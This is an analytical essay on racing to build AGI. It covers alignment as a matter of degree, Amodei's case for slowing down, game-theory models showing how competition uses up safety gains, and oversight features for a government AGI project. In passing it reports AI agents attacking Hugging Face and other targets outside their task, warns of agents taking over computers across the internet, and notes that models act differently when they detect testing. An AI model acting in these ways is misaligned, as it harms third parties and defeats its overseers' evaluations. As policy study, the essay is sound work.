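The builders of the atomic bomb could judge their success by whether it exploded. If alignment is a matter of degree, no single result can show that the leading government has done enough to resume racing. Unless researchers can define clear criteria, that government could use six months of its lead on alignment and still not know whether its system was safer.

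In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung concludes that value judgements strongly influence alignment research and that researchers handle this influence badly. He wants them to state their values openly and accept scrutiny from outsiders, including the public. A secret military project would make such scrutiny very difficult, and a small group of officials might decide alone what its system should refuse to do.

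Friederich and Dung conclude that comparing alignment to the Manhattan Project may encourage governments and companies to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. A government that expects to solve alignment just in time has less reason to slow down. A supporter of the defensive argument could drop the comparison and aim only to make the chance of losing control low enough that building the AI is safer than not building it. This goal treats alignment as a matter of degree and allows it to be imperfect. But it requires a usable estimate of the chance of losing control, which is hard to produce if nobody agrees on how to measure alignment.

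Experts also disagree about how hard the problem is. In the autumn 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 36 per cent of AI researchers called alignment harder than other problems in AI, and 21 per cent called it much harder. Most also considered it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. The survey predates most of today's experience with autonomous agents, so it is better evidence of how the field viewed the problem than of how long it would now take to solve.

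### A supporter of the defensive argument asks for more time

Amodei no longer thinks safety work can keep up with the present pace of AI development, even though he believes democracies must stay ahead of China. In his September essay, he said that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities as well as invest in safety. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that had nothing to do with their task.

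He considered that incident a warning about what stronger systems could do. He feared that if capabilities kept growing and alignment did not improve, a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this forecast.

Amodei also argues that extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception, so he thinks researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later systems. Today's models can do both. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. This supports Aschenbrenner's idea of slowing down at a late, critical stage.

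But Amodei wants more time than the United States could probably gain by giving up its lead. Anthropic's *2028* describes a favourable scenario in which that lead is 12 to 24 months. Even then, a delay of one or two years could erase it if China carried on. The United States could slow down and stay ahead only if its competitors slowed down too, which is why Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate and eventually wants an agreement with China.

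Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but doubts his priorities. He points out that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the commercial race, and that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the company's share offering. A leading company has an interest in rules that slow its competitors. That interest is a good reason for outsiders to help write the rules, but it does not show that alignment needs less time than Amodei thinks.

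### How competition can use up safety gains

If researchers find better ways to make AI safe, developers may respond by going faster. Gan calculates how much of the benefit this would erase in the model of three racing companies, which starts with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The safety yield is how much knowledge a month of safety research adds. The table shows what happens when that yield changes and the companies can change their speed.

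| Safety yield | Computing power for capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe at the original speed | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 95% | 86% | 89% | 7.4% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% higher | 61% | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 50% higher | 78% | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Twice as high | 95% | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

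A 25 per cent better yield from research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept to their original speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. With better research, another month of delay removes less danger, so each company has less reason to wait. Across the higher yields in the table, this speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain.

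The companies also speed up if safety research becomes less productive, because they then learn too little from each month of delay to justify falling behind. So evidence that alignment is harder than expected might not slow a race either.

Doing more safety research has a similar effect to doing it better. If every company had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, racing companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. If they also had to follow a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent. The percentages depend on Gan's assumed starting point, but most of the safety gain remains despite the faster race in every case, so alignment research is still well worth doing.

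In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues consider a state that can use the most powerful version of a technology it can build, use a weaker and safer version, or wait until it knows more. They find that safety research can make the powerful version just safe enough to tempt states that would otherwise have held back into using it.

In the model in their 2022 draft, making the most powerful version safer can greatly increase the overall chance of disaster. In one example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. The weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time the leader tries to use it. If the most powerful version has a 21 per cent chance, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and they use the weaker version only if the laggard catches up. Under the model's formulas, the overall chance of disaster is then about 4 per cent. If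 research cuts the risk of the powerful version to 16 per cent, both states use the most powerful version they have straight away, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent.

A defensive race probably involves more enmity than that. Bitter rivals use dangerous versions of a technology anyway, so making those versions safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements always help once a technology is safe enough, and that this point comes sooner when enmity is high. Safety research can therefore be most reliably useful in the most dangerous kind of race.

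Jensen and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on the alignment tax. They find that cheaper computing power makes a race between two equal developers less safe when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that a developer with a 90 per cent chance of causing no disaster quadruples its computing power without changing how it divides that power. Its chance of causing no disaster falls to 82 per cent if θ is 2, but rises to 93 per cent if θ is 0.5. Cheaper computing power could thus help or hurt a hurried builder, depending on whether safety becomes much harder to achieve as systems become more capable.

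Together, these models suggest that lowering the alignment tax and limiting speed work best in combination. A safety method that requires fewer resources gives a developer less reason to skip it, but the developer can still use the saved resources to move faster.

### What a hurried builder would need

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) drew on interviews with experts to recommend how the American government could build AGI itself with less risk. The project would continually assess how hard alignment was. Deception and cheating that persisted as models grew would suggest that it was hard, while methods for preventing them that kept working on larger models would suggest that it was easier.

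The people in charge would need this information in time. Technical staff would report to them at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. Both staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. Before each new stage, developers would have to show that it was safe to continue, and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress could refuse permission. The board would also limit what automated researchers were allowed to do.

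The builder would then need its chance of losing control to be low enough after any increase in speed. Suppose p is 10 per cent and has to fall to 7.7 per cent, as in the example at the start of this section. If faster development cancelled 30 per cent of any safety gain, as it roughly does in Gan's model, safety research would have to be good enough to cut p to 6.7 per cent if development stayed at its original speed.

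Showing that p was that low would be harder still. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below 7.7 per cent, a tester needs 38 independent trials without a failure. A developer can easily run 38 sandbox tests, but it can't repeatedly give a superintelligence control of real weapons to see whether it escapes. The sandbox results would be informative only if the system behaved the same way with real weapons, which is harder to establish when models detect signs that they are being tested.

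Finally, the builder would have to be able to change course if it found that it could not build AGI safely. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to keep the option of giving up rapid development and turning to diplomacy in that case. The government could use that option only if it could tolerate the possibility that its rival would finish first. A government that started the project because it considered that outcome intolerable would be under great pressure to continue, even if its researchers told it that alignment was failing.
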